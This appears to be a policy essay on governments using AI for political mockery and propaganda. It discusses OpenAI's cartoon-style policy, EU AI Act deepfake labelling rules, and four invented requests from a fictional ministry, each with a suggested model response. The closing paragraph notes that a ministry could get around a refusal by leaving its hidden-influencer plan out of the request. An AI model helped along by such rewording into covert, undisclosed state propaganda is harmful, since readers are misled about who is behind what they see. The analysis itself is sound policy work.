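Changing the style can remove the need for such a label. Before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden in a month, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). In October 2026 OpenAI announced a milder approach for a different kind of request. If a user asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT now produces a cartoonish illustration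 instead of a photorealistic image, so that people don't mistake an imagined scene for evidence.

The same technique would work well for Sudmark's weeping president. A cartoon of him would no longer look like real footage, and Norland could still make its joke. It wouldn't help the nurse, because her cartoon was never deceptive. OpenAI also rightly applies its bans on election interference and discouraging voting to cartoons, since a cartoon can still give the wrong polling date.

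These image tools matter less to Anthropic, which doesn't offer models that generate images, video or audio, as Tech Policy Press noted in June 2026. Claude can still write a script or caption for someone else's cartoon, so Anthropic has to rely more on the wording of requests and on contracts.

A contract could require Norland to print its name inside the frame, so that casual copies would keep it. Norland could also add its own C2PA record. OpenAI notes that news organisations and camera makers are adopting the standard to certify where their material comes from, and a foreign ministry could do the same. Norland would then have done its part to disclose the source, even though someone could still crop out the name and strip the record.

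### What EU law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish deepfakes, including public authorities, to disclose that AI made or altered them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty can also apply to an organisation outside the EU that posts a deepfake on the open internet. The guidelines aren't binding, and collecting a fine from a foreign ministry could be difficult. Some ministries might also invoke the Act's exclusion for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

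The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if the publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The publisher must consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI, not just an average viewer.

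The clockwork general almost certainly isn't a deepfake, because the Commission excludes impossible scenes that can't mislead, such as elephants driving cars. The realistic video of the weeping president is a deepfake, so Norland would have to label it clearly by the time each viewer first saw it. An invisible watermark wouldn't be enough.

Satire carries a lighter disclosure duty. The publisher must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's example is an altered image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. The satire has to be evident from signs such as exaggeration, where the work appears and what the audience expects. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary disclosure duty applies.

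A government could qualify as a satirist under this test, but the White House would probably have failed it. Its picture of Levy Armstrong showed no exaggeration, and people expect an official account to inform them. The Act doesn't require a label on the picture, however, because the White House published it before the labelling duty began.

EU law can allow a publisher to disclose who is responsible for a text instead of disclosing that AI wrote it. An organisation must normally label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It doesn't have to if a competent person has properly reviewed the text, including checking its facts, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the publisher to publicly name the responsible party. An embassy press officer who checks an AI-written statement and issues it in the embassy's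 name could therefore omit the AI label.

The guidelines are stricter about AI agents. An agent that talks to people must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Norland's agent would have to name Norland, whereas California's bot law would require it to disclose only that it is a bot.

The companies that make the tools have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Those with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. The marks concern how the content was made rather than who made it, and the Commission says that information about the creator shouldn't be processed for this purpose.

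The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out one way to comply and offers publishers an optional EU icon. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

For images and video, the code requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. But it requires no watermark for raw text shorter than 200 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which includes most jokes. The code exempts these passages because current techniques can't mark them reliably (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

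Breaking the Act's transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Labeling unlawful material doesn't make it lawful, so if a ministry labels a defamatory deepfake, the person it shows can still complain of defamation.

### Four requests, decided the same way

The deception and harm rules can be applied to any request through four questions. The table uses them on four invented requests from Norland.

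| Question | Embassy's cartoon | Air-strike video | Altered photograph | Influencers' joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the request involve hiding the source? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Could the content itself mislead viewers? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it break a harm rule that covers everyone? | No | Yes | Not clearly | No |
| Does Norland have power over the person it mocks? | No | It names nobody | Yes | No |
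| Outcome | Draw it | Refuse this version | Refuse | Refuse this plan |

The embassy asks for a cartoon of Sudmark's president as a clockwork general and says it will post the drawing on its official account. The model should draw it because the target is a head of state over whom Norland has no special power. The drawing also contains no false claim, so the model doesn't need proof that the embassy will sign it. If the drawing later appears on the fake peace group's page, the company can close the account.

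Some people would still refuse because they think a company shouldn't let any government use its tools in a quarrel. Others would hesitate if Norland's army were massing at Sudmark's border, since the joke might then be a threat.

**The ministry's air-strike video.** Norland's defence ministry wants to publish, under its own name, a realistic video of its air force hitting a Sudmark barracks and soldiers running from the flames, set to a cheerful pop song. The model should refuse this version because it celebrates people's deaths, and neither an AI label nor the ministry's seal changes that. The model could instead offer a plainly animated film that explains what the air force hit and why.

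Reasonable people would disagree most about this case. Some would refuse the animated film too, because it still promotes a war. Others would point out that John Ford's *The Battle of Midway* also stirred up feeling against an enemy, and that an invaded country has good reason to cheer when it destroys the invader's bombers. The rule allows Norland to celebrate the destroyed aircraft but not the burning crews, and that distinction can be hard to apply to a real battle.

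Police in Norland have arrested a bus driver at a demonstration. The interior ministry uploads her photograph and asks the model to add tears for a post on its official account. The model should refuse because the government is prosecuting her, so its mockery could frighten her and anyone thinking of joining the next demonstration. A label or a cartoon style could correct the false impression that she had cried, but the mockery could still frighten people.

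The model could still help the ministry blur the prisoner's face, which the European Commission treats as standard editing. People might disagree about protecting her if she were a former prime minister with excellent lawyers and millions of supporters. The rule would still protect her, because fame doesn't give her power over the prosecutors. A company that put more weight on political satire might allow a cartoon of her.

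**The influencers' joke.** Norland's information ministry wants a two-line joke about Sudmark's president for twelve popular influencers to post. It is paying them and asks that the posts look spontaneous. The model should refuse because the ministry wants the payment hidden, though it could write the same joke for posts that name Norland as the sponsor. The joke is no crueller than the embassy's cartoon, and an AI label wouldn't help because the posts mislead readers about the payment, not about the use of AI.

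The case is harder if the ministry pays no one and instead publishes the joke on its own website and invites supporters to copy it. Some people would see this as ordinary campaigning, since anyone could find the original. Others would want every copy to name the ministry, and American auditors faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for a similar campaign in 2015.

The ministry can also avoid the refusal by asking for a joke without mentioning the influencers. The model would probably write it, and a two-line joke is too short to carry a watermark that might later help the company find it.
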